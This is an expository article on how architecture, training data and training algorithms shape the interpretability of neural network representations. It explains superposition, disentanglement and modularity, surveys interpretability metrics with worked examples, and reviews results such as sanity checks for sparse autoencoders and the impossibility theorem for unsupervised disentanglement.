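# How architecture, training data and training algorithm affect the interpretability of learned representations

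## What an interpretable representation is, and which design choices could affect it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function performs a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Interpretability research studies which properties of the input a network represents internally, where it represents them and how it combines them to produce an output. Two networks can perform the same task equally well but differ considerably in how hard this is to work out. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (Whitney, 2016), a master's thesis at MIT, illustrates why this matters with a doctor who uses a diagnostic model to help plan a treatment and so needs to reason about the factors inside it.

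### The parts of a network

A network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, usually adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the result. One common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Another, tanh, squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. A unit is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a channel. Convolutional networks process images by applying the same small filters across the whole picture, and each channel holds the results of one filter.

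A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. A layer's representation of that input is the list of all its units' activations. For a layer of n units, this list is a point in an n-dimensional space with one axis per unit.

The training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The optimiser is the procedure that changes the weights to reduce the loss. The standard family of optimisers is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small batch of examples, calculates which way each weight should move to lower the loss on that batch, moves it slightly, and repeats. The usual loss depends only on the outputs, so it does not directly constrain the middle layers.

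### Features, units and directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is red" or "mentions a dog", but the term is hard to define precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit. It tentatively favours the last. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) argues against defining features by whether people can understand them, because networks may rely on patterns that people do not recognise.

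Networks often seem to represent a feature as a direction in activation space. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". A feature's direction may lie along the axis of a single unit, or between the axes and involve many units.

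A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one property that people can recognise, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones, for example to both pictures of cats and pictures of cars. If every unit were monosemantic, a researcher could label the units one by one and then study the connections between them.

One explanation of polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but Elhage and colleagues trained a small network that represented five features in two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon, when each feature was absent from most inputs. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature makes its neighbours appear weakly active too. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so the interference does little harm.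 The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a high-dimensional layer has room for many features.

Researchers who suspect superposition often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They hope that each direction will be easier to interpret than the layer's units. A circuit is the subset of units and connections that carries out one behaviour of the network. In an image classifier, a circuit might consist of units for wheels and windows and their connections to a unit for cars.

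### Disentangled, modular and readable

People often run three properties together when they call a network interpretable.

A representation is disentangled if it has separate coordinates for the separate factors that generated the data. In Whitney's example of a video of a room, if one coordinate records whether the lights are on, flipping the switch changes nearly every pixel but only that coordinate. Disentangled representations are usually easier to read, but Whitney describes a possible exception in stock prices, where the most independent axis of variation might be a blend of public opinion, consumer confidence and guesses about the US central bank's next move. A network with one coordinate for this blend would be disentangled but hard to read, and giving each ingredient its own coordinate would make it easier to read but less faithful to the way the data vary.

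A network is modular if its units form groups that are densely connected internally or have a specialised function, and that have only weak links to the rest of the network. Modules can be sparsely connected to each other without being very specialised in function. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two modules of 25 units, each of which received its own image of a handwritten digit. The task required each module to identify its own digit and to get roughly one bit of information about the other digit. They found weak specialisation on three different tests even when only about a tenth of the possible connections between the modules were in place. Specialisation rose sharply only when they removed nearly all of those connections.

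A network's functions can also be modular without any specialised units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks (which process a sequence step by step) on eleven cognitive tasks. They tested for a double dissociation between two of the tasks, meaning that removing one part of the network damages only the first task and removing another part damages only the second. In networks with tanh activations, removing individual units gave a dissociation score of 0.00. Removing directions after rotating the activation space gave 0.37, and a more flexible linear change of axes gave 0.47. The two functions were therefore partly separable, but removing individual units did not reveal this.

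A network can also have a disentangled representation without being modular. For example, its last layer might represent position, size and colour in three separate units, while every unit in the earlier layers contributes to all three. The final representation would be disentangled, but most damage to the earlier layers would impair the representation of all three factors.

Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018) splits disentanglement into modularity (each coordinate depends on at most one factor), compactness (each factor occupies only one or a few coordinates) and explicitness (a simple function can recover the factor's value). Modularity in this sense is unrelated to groups of units or their wiring. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) treats it as the property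 that corresponds to disentanglement. Papers also disagree about the other criteria. For example, the definition in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) allows a single factor to take up several coordinates.

### Same outputs, different units

Good performance does not guarantee readable units. For example, a layer with two units could represent coloured shapes by using the first unit for colour (1 for red, −1 for blue) and the second for shape (1 for a square, −1 for a circle). If the activations are rotated by 45 degrees, the first unit holds (colour − shape)/√2 and the second holds (colour + shape)/√2.

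| Object | Original units | Rotated units | Original after ReLU | Rotated after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Red circle | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Without the ReLU, the next layer can undo the rotation through its weights. It recovers colour by adding the two rotated activations and dividing by √2, and shape by subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2. If the next layer originally computed Wh from the activations h, it now computes (WR⁻¹)(Rh), where R is the rotation. This equals Wh for every input, so the outputs and the loss are unchanged. But each unit now mixes colour and shape. The first unit, for example, is strongly positive for red circles, strongly negative for blue squares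 and zero for everything else.

This example involves no superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 45-degree rotation to show that the units become polysemantic while the two feature directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost.

The argument applies to layers of any size, as long as there are only linear operations between the rotation and its reversal. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives the complete set of optimal weights for two-layer linear networks. For a task about items in a hierarchy, this set includes a perfect solution whose hidden activations trace the shape of an elephant. Requiring low error on new data or robustness to noisy inputs does not remove this freedom. Choosing a solution with the smallest sum of squared weights reduces it, because the training data then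 determine how similar the representations of any two inputs are. But rotating the whole representation leaves that sum unchanged, so individual units remain arbitrary.

Most real layers have an activation function, which can make a rotation lose information. In the ReLU columns of the table, the original units still distinguish all four objects, but the rotated units give (0, 0) for both blue objects, so no later layer can distinguish those two. A large enough bias would prevent this by keeping every activation positive, so ReLU makes this rotation harder to use but doesn't rule it out.

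A layer like this has a privileged basis, which is a set of axes that the architecture or the optimiser treats differently from rotated axes, so features may line up with single units. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) notes that tanh and most other activation functions create one because they act on each unit separately. There is some evidence that this matters in practice. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) found that retraining the later layers of an image network could not undo random rotations, and *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that image networks with different random seeds match better along their unit axes than along random ones. A privileged basis makes alignment possible but does not guarantee it. Superposition works against alignment, because features that outnumber units cannot each have their own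 unit.

Networks that perform equally well can also differ by more than a choice of axes. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so a researcher can display each unit's behaviour as an image. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by selecting the ones they liked while an evolutionary algorithm varied the underlying networks. The second has the same architecture, but the researchers started it from new random weights and trained it with SGD to copy the skull.

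In the bred network, distinct units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and left-right symmetry appears in the early layers. Changing one particular weight alters the height of the mouth and leaves the rest intact. In the SGD network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the image. Kumar and colleagues also found disorder along other axes, so rotation seems an unlikely explanation. This is a position paper about tiny networks, so little can be inferred from it about large ones, but it does establish that the same architecture can produce the same outputs with very different internal organisation. Lehman and Stanley (2026), who also co-wrote the position paper, report in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* that the better organised networks lose less of what they had learned when further training covers only part of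 the input, provided that the new material suits their existing organisation.

Task loss alone does not determine how interpretable a network is. If some kinds of network are reliably more interpretable than others, something else in their design must be responsible.

### Which choices could matter

Architecture, training data and the training algorithm could each affect interpretability. Architecture covers depth (the number of layers), width (the number of units per layer), the activation function, normalisation (steps that rescale activations to a standard range), routing and connectivity. Routing determines which parts of the network process a given input. A mixture of experts, for example, sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many sub-networks. Connectivity determines which weights can differ from zero. Nearly all weights are nonzero in a dense network, while a weight-sparse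 network has nearly all of them fixed at zero. Width might matter because it limits how many features fit without overlap. The activation function might matter too, since Saha and colleagues found that 74% of units specialised in one of two tasks when they used softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, compared with 30% when they used tanh.

Training data vary in content, diversity, the correlations between properties and how often each property occurs. If every red object in the data is square, a network can do well without separating colour from shape. Frequency affects superposition because rare features interfere with one another less often.

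The training algorithm includes the objective (what the model is trained to produce, such as correct labels or an accurate copy of the input), the optimiser, regularisation and initialisation (the choice of starting weights). Regularisation adds penalties or noise during training. One form is dropout, which switches off random units. Bereska and Gavves mention the hypothesis that dropout spreads each feature over several units and so makes units polysemantic. The random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data, so it can change the result even when every deliberate choice stays the same.

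Real networks usually differ in several of these respects at once. An image classifier trained on labelled photographs and a newer one trained on captions may have different architectures, data, objectives and optimisers, so if one is more readable, we can't tell from the comparison which difference is responsible. Even the two skull networks, which share an architecture, differ in several ways. The first network's architecture and weights evolved together under human selection, with no fixed target, while the second was trained by SGD from random weights to reproduce a finished picture.

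Changing one design choice at a time helps isolate its effect, though that effect may depend on what the experimenter held constant. When Béna and Goodman gave each module its own digit, specialisation depended mainly on the number of connections between modules. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered more. There was little specialisation if the two digits were strongly correlated in the data.

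## How interpretability is measured, and how far the measures can be trusted

To test whether a design choice makes networks more interpretable, researchers need to quantify interpretability. Their measures capture different properties. Concept overlap, human prediction tasks and automated descriptions estimate how readable single units or directions are. Disentanglement scores compare a representation's coordinates with the known factors in the data. Normalised cut estimates how modular the weights are, and circuit size estimates how much of a network a person must study to explain one behaviour.

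### Overlap with labelled concepts

One approach is to check where in an image a unit responds. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled with more than a thousand objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels a concept occupies.

For each unit in a convolutional network, they recorded the activation at every location in every image and set a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of locations. They enlarged the activation maps to the size of the labels, marked the pixels above the threshold, and calculated the intersection over union (IoU) with each concept:

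IoU = (marked pixels inside the concept) / (pixels that are marked, inside the concept, or both)

The pixel counts include all images with labels in the concept's category. If a unit has 1,000 marked pixels, the concept covers 4,000 and they share 400, the intersection over union (IoU) is 400 / (1,000 + 4,000 − 400) = 0.087. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its IoU is above 0.04, so this one qualifies even though 600 of its 1,000 marked pixels lie outside the concept. A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the detector counts but not the ranking of networks.

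They also asked crowd workers whether the automatic labels described the image patches that most activated each unit. The test included only units that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones, because Broden has too few labels for simple visual patterns.

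A unit that responds to an unlabelled property therefore gets a low score, however easy it is to interpret. A polysemantic unit can get a high score because the method keeps only the best-matching label, so a unit that responds to both cats and cars could count as a cat detector. The method also ignores the weaker 99.5% of a unit's activations, which lowers the scores for concepts that fill much of the image. For example, every pixel in Broden has a colour label. If grey covered 20% of all pixels, a unit whose strongest 0.5% of activations all fell on grey would score only about 0.5/20 = 0.025 and would not count as a grey detector. A wider layer also has more chances to produce detectors, so raw counts from layers of different widths are hard to compare.

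### Predicting a unit's response

Another approach is to test whether people can learn what a unit responds to. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. These were either photographs or synthetic images optimised for the purpose. The participants then saw two new photographs and picked the one they expected to activate the unit more. The score is the proportion of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%.

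Thirty people judged each unit. If 24 were right, the unit would score 0.80, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.07. Because scores for single units are this rough, the study compares networks by their averages over about 84 sampled units each. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in one older network, GoogLeNet, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

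Scores depend heavily on the choice of new images. With photographs as references, scores were about 80% when the new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. Scores fell sharply when the researchers repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activations. With synthetic references, they fell almost to chance. Units that scored well on the easy version did not reliably score well on the harder ones. The activations had a single peak that tapered off smoothly, which is evidence against the objection that moderate activations reflect a separate kind of response and make the harder test unfair. So people could recognise what activates a unit most without understanding much of its other behaviour.

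The task also does not test monosemanticity, because if the reference images include both cats and cars, a participant can still correctly pick a new photograph of a cat.

### Disentanglement scores

When researchers know the factors that generated the data, they can check directly whether each factor has its own coordinate. The mutual information gap does this with two quantities from information theory. The entropy H of a factor is the number of bits needed to specify its value, which is 2 bits for four equally likely colours. The mutual information I between a coordinate and a factor is the number of bits that the coordinate reveals about the factor. For K factors z₁ to z_K, the score is

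MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(best coordinate; zₖ) − I(runner-up; zₖ)] / H(zₖ)

Suppose a factor has an entropy of 2 bits. If the best coordinate carries 1.5 bits about it and the second-best carries 0.3, the factor scores (1.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.6. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the original units score 1 because one unit carries the full bit about colour and the other carries none, and likewise for shape. After the 45-degree rotation, each unit carries half a bit about each factor, so the score is 0.

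The disentanglement, completeness and informativeness scores start from a predictor instead. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* describes a version in which researchers train decision trees to predict each factor from all the coordinates, then record how important each coordinate was for each prediction. This gives a table R with a row for each factor and a column for each coordinate. Disentanglement is

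D = Σⱼ ρⱼ (1 − H(column j))

Here ρⱼ is coordinate j's share of all the importance in the table, and H is the entropy of column j after it is scaled to sum to 1. The base of the logarithm is chosen so that H runs from 0 to 1. With two factors, a coordinate whose importance is 90% for colour and 10% for shape has an entropy of 0.47 and scores 0.53, while one with an even split scores 0. Completeness applies the same calculation to the rows, so it is high when each factor depends on few coordinates. Informativeness is the prediction error.

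These scores can disagree completely. Suppose one of two units takes four values, one for each combination of colour and shape, and the other is constant. The mutual information gap is at its maximum of 1, because only one unit carries information about either factor. Completeness is also 1, but disentanglement is 0, because the first unit is equally important for both factors. Conversely, if two units each hold an exact copy of colour, the mutual information gap for colour is 0 although both units are monosemantic.

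The modularity score from the work on the F-statistic loss avoids both problems by checking whether each coordinate carries information about more than one factor. For each coordinate, it sums the squared mutual information with every factor except the best-matching one. It then divides this sum by (N − 1) times the squared mutual information with the best match, where N is the number of factors, and subtracts the result from 1.

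*A Sober Look* compared seven measures of disentanglement and found that they do not always agree on which representations are disentangled. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions, and some from how each measure estimates the relations between coordinates and factors, so the paper also computed scores for every pairing of an estimation method with a scoring rule. All the measures require a list of the true factors, which is available for images drawn by a program but not for text from the web.

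### Normalised cut

To measure modularity in the wiring, researchers can treat a network as a graph. Each unit is a node, and the strength of each connection is the absolute value of its weight. For a given division of the units into groups, the normalised cut is

Ncut = Σ over groups (strength of connections leaving the group) / (total connection strength at the group's units)

The denominator counts a connection inside the group twice, once at each end. Suppose a network has two groups, each with internal connections of total strength 9, and connections of total strength 2 between them. Each denominator is 9 + 9 + 2 = 20, so Ncut = 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If all units were connected equally strongly, splitting them into two equal halves would give an Ncut of about 1. A lower Ncut means a more modular network. There are too many possible groupings to try them all, so algorithms search for a good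 one.

This score can change even when the network still computes the same function. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If the unit receives input from group A and sends output to group B, this rescaling makes it appear to belong strongly to A, while the opposite rescaling makes it appear to belong to B. Comparing scores therefore requires a consistent way of scaling the weights.

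The normalised cut also needs a baseline, because a few large weights or many zeros can lower it by chance. Shuffling the weights within each layer provides one, since this keeps their sizes but removes their learned arrangement. Even a score well below this baseline would not show that the groups have different functions, because Béna and Goodman's sparsely connected modules were still only weakly specialised.

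### The smallest sufficient circuit

Circuit size applies to one behaviour at a time. Researchers choose a narrow task and a target loss, then look for the smallest set C of units or connections that meets the target when they disable everything else:

minimise |C| subject to loss(C) ≤ target

Researchers can disable a unit by fixing its activation at zero or at its average over the data, and the two methods may give different circuits. The possible circuits are too numerous to search fully, since even 100 units have about 10³⁰ subsets. The size of any circuit found is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest one, and one network may appear to have smaller circuits only because the search worked better on it.

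Measured circuit size also depends on the target loss. Suppose one network needs 40 connections to reach a loss of 0.15 and another needs 600. If the second network needs only 50 to reach 0.20, it uses 550 more connections for a small final improvement. Reporting circuit size at several target losses reveals this, while reporting it only at 0.15 does not.

A small circuit can still be hard to interpret, because its units may all be polysemantic. Testing it on a narrow task can hide this. For example, a unit that responds to both quotation marks and chemical names will look monosemantic if the test data contain no chemical names.

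### Automated descriptions

A latent is one entry in a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary, with its own direction and its own activation for each input. Sparse autoencoders often have tens of thousands of latents, which makes human tests impractical. Researchers instead give a language model the text excerpts that most activate a latent and ask it for a short description. They then test whether a language model can use the description to predict the latent's behaviour on other text.

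The test has several versions. In simulation, the model predicts the activation on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. In detection, it identifies which excerpts contain an activating token. In fuzzing, it is given excerpts with some tokens highlighted and predicts whether the highlighted tokens activate the latent. Detection and fuzzing take much less compute than simulation.

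If the model correctly classifies 44 of 50 activating excerpts and 46 of 50 non-activating ones, the accuracy is 0.90. Some studies instead report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher rating than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 on either scale.

A high score means the description predicts when the latent is active. It does not show whether the network learned the described property or uses it.

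### Automated scores on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by applying the whole procedure to networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models, and they first convert each token into an embedding.

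They compared each trained model with three randomised versions. The first was the copy saved before training began. The second replaced every trained weight matrix with random values of the same mean and variance. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that even two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

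They trained sparse autoencoders on 100 million tokens of activations from each version, sampled 100 latents per autoencoder, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and test the descriptions. On the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection scores and measures of how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed the activations followed a similar pattern. Repeating part of the experiment with a billion tokens gave similar results.

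The latents in the randomised models differed from those in the trained model, and many responded to a single token. One latent in a model with random weights was active on "Stark" in Starkville, the name of a lighting company and Tony Stark. The language model described it as responding to nouns for individuals or entities with authority. In the trained model, a latent in the eighth layer responded to phrases about economic development.

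Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. A latent that responds to one token scores 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens scores 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. High entropy isn't evidence of abstraction on its own, because the noise control had high entropy as well.

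A likely reason for the high scores is that a random network still treats the same token similarly each time. If the embeddings x are a sum of a few feature directions, x = Dz, multiplying them by a random matrix W gives WDz, a sum of the same few features along new directions, which a sparse autoencoder can find. In small experiments, random networks also made their inputs look sparser, even when the inputs were noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

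Earlier studies were more favourable. As Heap and colleagues recount, Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that automated scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. The Pythia results partly agree, since the gap between trained and random models was larger for the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also suggest that language is unusual because rare words correspond to meaningful concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. Their test covers one model family and one text dataset. It shows that a high average score is weak evidence of learned features, but not that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

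### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder computes an activation zⱼ for each latent, and its decoder rebuilds the network's activations as Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ plus a constant, where dⱼ is the latent's direction. The usual measure of accuracy is

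explained variance = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

The first test used artificial data built from known directions. Each data point was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The four types of autoencoder tested had the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When the directions occurred at very different rates, as features do in practice, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input, recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore explain most of the variance even when most of its directions are wrong.

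The tests on real activations used Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, and compared fully trained autoencoders with three deliberately weakened versions. The table gives averages over three random seeds for one type of autoencoder at a middle layer. Probing accuracy is how well the single most relevant latent predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review; chance accuracy is 0.5. For the editing score, researchers transfer latent values from, for example, "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still has its residents speaking French.

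| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to random starting values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The automated description score was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed close to their starting values. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

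Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they conclude that the random baselines match full training. No single baseline matches it on every measure. Their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, with frozen directions for probing and nearly frozen ones for editing. Across all their settings, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

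The most successful baseline is also only partly random. Its directions can learn, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which allows it to turn by up to 37 degrees. This leaves plenty of room for learning, because a direction that turns that far can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, while two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. However, tightening the limit to 0.95 only lowered probing accuracy from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. These results suggest that the scores are not very sensitive to whether the directions are right, so small differences between scores mean little.

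### Different training runs, different latents

If sparse autoencoders found a network's true features, separate training runs should find the same ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises three studies of this. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learn substantially different latents. Lan and colleagues (2024) found that the spaces spanned by the latents are still similar, even across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and lie in small subspaces that recur from run to run. On that account, autoencoders might, for example, reliably find the same plane but pick different axes within it. This is more reassuring than if the differences were pure noise, but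 it is still a problem for anyone labelling individual latents.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data. They matched latents from a smaller run one-to-one with latents from a run on 500 million tokens, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and the decoder, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings agreed and both similarities were above 0.7. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2% of latents were shared after 5 million tokens and 28.9% after 50 million, even though reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token run.

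The two pairings agreed far more often than this, for 67% of latents after 5 million tokens, but agreement alone is weak evidence. In one matched pair of moderate similarity, the latent from the small run responded to medical words and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. Some of the agreement may therefore come from shared initial weights.

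The same experiments give another reason not to rely on automated descriptions alone. When Ghosh and colleagues trained on unusually varied activations instead of a random sample, description scores improved in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction generally got worse.

### Controls for comparing designs

To compare two designs fairly, researchers need networks with similar task loss. Otherwise one network may be more readable only because it has learned less, and the untrained Pythia models are an extreme case. Researchers can match the loss by stopping the better network's training early or enlarging the weaker network, but then the networks also differ in training length or size. Training each design at several sizes and plotting interpretability against loss is more informative.

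Several random seeds are also necessary, both for the networks and for any sparse autoencoders trained on them. The probing accuracy of Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained autoencoder had a standard deviation of 0.026 across three seeds. If two designs each had three runs and varied this much, their average accuracies would have to differ by about 0.06 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Most of the gaps in probing accuracy in the table above are smaller than that or close to it.

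Each design also needs its own random-network baseline, because architecture can affect a score before training. Heap and colleagues found that automated scores rose with model size in randomised models as well as trained ones. Much of the increase in trained models could therefore come from size alone, so comparing only those models would not show that larger models learn more interpretable features.

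## Whether a network can separate the factors in its data without labels

Computing a disentanglement score requires a list of the true factors, which most datasets lack. In the late 2010s, many researchers hoped that a network could learn the factors from unlabelled images alone. Most of them used variants of one architecture, the variational autoencoder (VAE).

### The variational autoencoder

Like a sparse autoencoder, a VAE has an encoder and a decoder, but it compresses each input into a short list of numbers, the code. The encoder produces a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for each coordinate j of the code. The decoder receives a random sample from the Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with that mean and variance. After training, researchers usually treat the means as the representation.

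Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where x is the input, z is the sampled code and q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution of codes for that input. The first term is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original input, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term involves the prior p(z), a fixed distribution that normally consists of independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from this prior. For Gaussians it is

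KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1)

A coordinate that has mean 0 and variance 1 for every input has a KL penalty of zero, but it carries no information about the input to the decoder. A coordinate with mean 1 and variance 0.1 has a penalty of ½(1 + 0.1 + 2.3 − 1) = 1.2. With β = 1, using it lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 1.2.

Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE, and the β-VAE uses a larger value, such as 4. Averaged over the data, the KL term equals the information the code carries about the input plus the divergence between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. A larger β therefore limits the information in the code and pushes its coordinates towards independence, but also makes reconstructions blurrier. Researchers hoped that independent coordinates would match the separate factors.

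### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the independence of the factors is not enough to separate them without labels. If two or more independent, continuous factors z generate the data, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor.

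The proof is short when the factors are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. For d factors, their joint density is

p(z) = (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−‖z‖²/2)

The density of z depends only on the length of z, which a rotation A does not change. The rotated factors ẑ = Az therefore have the same density and are also independent. If every entry of A is nonzero, as in a rotation of two factors by 45 degrees, each coordinate of ẑ mixes all the original factors.

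Let g be the process that turns factors into images. Another process, ĝ(ẑ) = g(Aᵀẑ), undoes the rotation and then applies g. Both produce the same images equally often. An algorithm given only the images therefore cannot determine whether z or ẑ generated them, and no representation can be disentangled with respect to both. With two factors, any rotation angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees gives such an alternative, so there are infinitely many alternatives.

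Non-Gaussian factors are easier to distinguish from their rotations, because rotating them usually makes them dependent. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the original units are independent but the rotated ones are not, since one is always zero when the other isn't. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence. As Locatello and colleagues recount, Comon (1994) showed that it can recover independent non-Gaussian sources from a linear mixture. But the theorem also allows nonlinear functions, which can remove the dependence. Its general proof transforms each factor separately to make it Gaussian, rotates the result, and then transforms each coordinate back to its original distribution, so the new coordinates are independent too.

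The theorem concerns what unlabelled data can determine, so it leaves open what a particular network will learn. A network may have inductive biases, built-in tendencies that lead it to one of the equivalent solutions. Locatello and colleagues conclude that separating the factors requires both biases that lead the model to certain solutions and data structured so that those solutions are correct. A bias towards simple functions may not help much in the Gaussian case, because the decoder can absorb a rotation into its first layer of weights. The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

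### A trial of 12,600 autoencoders

The same paper tested how well six methods worked in practice: the β-VAE; AnnealedVAE, which gradually raises the amount of information the code can carry; FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, which penalise statistical dependence between coordinates; and DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II, which penalise correlations between coordinates in two slightly different ways.

Locatello and colleagues trained every method at six regularisation strengths (set by β in some methods) with 50 random seeds on seven image data sets. This produced 12,600 models, of which they released more than 10,000. All the models had the same convolutional architecture, the same optimiser and a code of ten coordinates. The dSprites data set contains simple white shapes that vary in properties such as size and position. Three variants add random colours, a noisy background or patches of Munch's *The Scream*.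 The other three data sets, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D, contain images of three-dimensional objects.

They calculated six disentanglement scores for each model, including the mutual information gap, and used regression to find what predicted them. On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance. The method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. The results differed greatly between data sets, as the table shows. Each figure in the table is an average over the six scores, and the strength column gives the extra variance explained by adding strength to method.

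| Data set | Method | Regularisation strength | Random seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 14% | 24% |
| dSprites | 34% | 26% | 41% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 16% | 60% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 36% | 44% |
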